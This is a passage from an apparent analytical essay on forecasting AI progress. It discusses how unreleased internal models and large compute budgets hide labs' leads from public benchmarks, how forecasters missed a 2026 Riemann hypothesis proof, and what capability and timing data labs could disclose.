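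By a rough estimate from the same numbers, Mythos Preview's lead over all public models in general ability lasted about two months, less than the 105 days that Anthropic's own customers waited. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's version of the index, almost the same as Fable 5's score on Epoch's, so the two scales seem to match at that level. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 on Anthropic's scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 on Epoch's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos in February. The estimate relies on one model to match the two scales, but it fits Naam's view that Mythos was partly catching up. It also leaves out hacking, where Mythos's advantage was larger.

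A steady public trend doesn't rule out a growing hidden lead, however. Let I be the score of a lab's best internal model and d the delay before the public gets it. The public trend is then

public progress per year = internal progress per year × (1 − yearly growth in d)

If internal progress sped up from 14 to 21 points a year while the delay grew by four months every year, the public index would still rise by 21 × (1 − 1/3) = 14 points a year. A jump would appear only when the lab shortened the delay again, and a model like Model 2, which its developer never sells, would produce no jump. So the test counts against the idea that labs had a large stock of models that they have since released, but it provides little evidence about models they have never released, which are the ones Mills's sources were describing.

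The index is even less useful for finding a budget gap. Epoch gives each model one score, whatever the reasoning setting, so its table lists GPT-5.5 at 158.6 on both the low and the extra-high setting. The closest thing to a budget effect is the difference between OpenAI's Pro models and the standard versions, which use less computing on each answer and are scored separately. Depending on the model and the edition, Pro scores are about 0.5 to 2.7 points higher, or roughly two to ten weeks of normal progress. None of these runs resembles 10,000 agents working on one problem for 88 hours, and the index would not change if a lab multiplied its budget for important work by a thousand.

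### What forecasters have to work with

Forecasters now routinely use METR's time horizons. Most of the models METR measures are already on sale or shared with outside organisations, and the results appear some time after the lab first uses the model. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, 73 days after Anthropic began using it. If horizons double every four months, that delay puts the chart behind by a factor of about 1.5. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can no longer show clearly how far ahead the best models are.

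Outside testers sometimes get a model before its release, but forecasters can't easily use that to work out the delay. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the public information and found that the length of outside testing was undisclosed for many models. For example, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch but didn't say how long they had access. The version testers see can also differ from the one customers get.

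The AI Futures Project uses inside evidence more directly, and its estimates depend heavily on it. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that AI currently speeds up coding by a factor of 2. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. His other evidence included an internal survey at Anthropic, which averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. He assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months.

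Under that assumption, a true starting value of 4 would put coding speed-ups about eight months ahead of Kokotajlo's median path, and a value of 1.04 would put them about 23 months behind it. The range of evidence on this one input therefore shifts the timing by more than two and a half years. Only the labs have the staff, models and records to narrow that range much, but their staff surveys are weak evidence.

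The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, looks much further ahead. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents answered in April and May, before the year's most famous proofs. A hidden lead of a few months would barely change a forecast for 2050, but a hidden speed-up in AI progress could change it a lot.

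Suppose a forecaster wants to know when any lab will first reach a capability 30 points above today's best public model. The public trend is 15 points a year, so the forecast is two years. But if the best internal model is already 5 points ahead, the lab needs only 20 months to gain the other 25. If the lab is also progressing 1.5 times as fast as the public trend, it needs about 13 months. Not knowing the size of the lead adds four months of error, and not knowing the lab's speed adds nearly seven more.

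Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research and development. Respondents were forecasting scores that would be public, on tests with a visible trend, so a hidden lead would not have made them wrong. A hidden lead matters much more for forecasts of when something will first be done, because a lab can do it with a model and budget that public trends don't reflect.

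### The Riemann hypothesis as a missed forecast

After Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Mowshowitz reproduces a chart of the forecast from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, and adds that in July the projection was still in the 2040s. He cautions that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

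Metaculus's own pages support the broad picture but not the exact date. Around November 2025, the page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question by the user isinlor (2020), also listed a forecast of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, from 21 forecasters. It listed June 2035 for a different question, about when an AI working independently would settle any Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2035 figure for the Riemann hypothesis therefore rests on Yudkowsky's post and the chart that Mowshowitz copied.

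Other forecasters were more optimistic. Around June 2026, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 41.9% chance that an AI would resolve the hypothesis before 2035, according to a copy on CoinRithm. If the chance were the same every year, the median date would be about 2037, even though the question didn't count a proof by people alone.

The proof came much earlier than forecasters expected. The Metaculus median was mid-2035, which implies a probability of about 0.9% for a proof in the next 40 days if the chance per year is constant. Mowshowitz also shows a forecast by Claude that gave 0.05% for a 40-day window, nearly 20 times lower, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

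Events with a probability of 0.9% sometimes happen, so the proof alone doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly. Stronger evidence is that the forecast moved from 2059 to the 2040s to 2035 within about a year. If the forecasters had taken full account of the evidence each time, they would have been as likely to move it later as earlier.

Much of that evidence was public by early October, including Claude's zeta result, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts. It was also reasonable to predict a late date. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. The zeta result hadn't brought a proof any closer. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey,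 a leading specialist on the hypothesis, as saying, "I really did not see this coming at all."

Forecasters didn't know how capable Anthropic's unreleased model was, or that Alpöge had been making progress with it since early October. But on 13 November, a week before the announcement, Alpöge didn't yet have the proof. An outsider who knew everything Anthropic knew that day would surely have given a probability above 0.9%, but probably wouldn't have predicted a proof the following week. Alpöge found the proof late on the 15th, and for the five days until the announcement, the forecast was wrong only because the proof was secret.

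The hidden lead explains some of the miss, but probably less of it than forecasters' slowness to react to public results. Afterwards, on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. Such a large move after one announcement suggests that traders know little about what the labs can do with their best models and largest budgets.

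### What labs could disclose

The most useful figure would be a regular score for each lab's best internal model, even if the lab never plans to sell it, on a shared index such as Epoch's. A few scores in a row would show how large the model gap is and whether it is growing, which the public index can't. A quarterly score published three months late would still provide most of the benefit, because forecasters could correct for a known delay. Anthropic's figures for Model 2 and OpenAI's perplexity chart come close to this, but each company used its own measure and chose when to publish it.

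A single score would still leave out the budget. For any major result, a lab could publish the total tokens and number of agents it used, how many other problems it tried at similar cost, and what its best public model did with the same budget and harness. OpenAI gave token and agent counts for Navier–Stokes. If it had also published a run by Astra with the same budget and harness, outsiders could have begun to separate the model's contribution from the budget's, and to judge whether falling prices alone would ever bring such a result within a customer's reach.

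Forecasters who model AI research would gain more from a good measurement of how much agents speed it up. A lab could randomly assign comparable tasks to staff with and without its best agents, then publish the results and how it chose the tasks. METR has found such experiments hard to run accurately. Even a rough experiment could do more than another staff survey to narrow the range of starting values that Kokotajlo had to choose from.

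The easiest disclosure for a company is the date its staff first used a model for real work. Every system card could include it, as Anthropic's documentation did for Mythos. The date would reveal almost nothing to competitors, because the model would already be on sale, and after a year or two of releases anyone could calculate whether the delay between internal use and release was growing.
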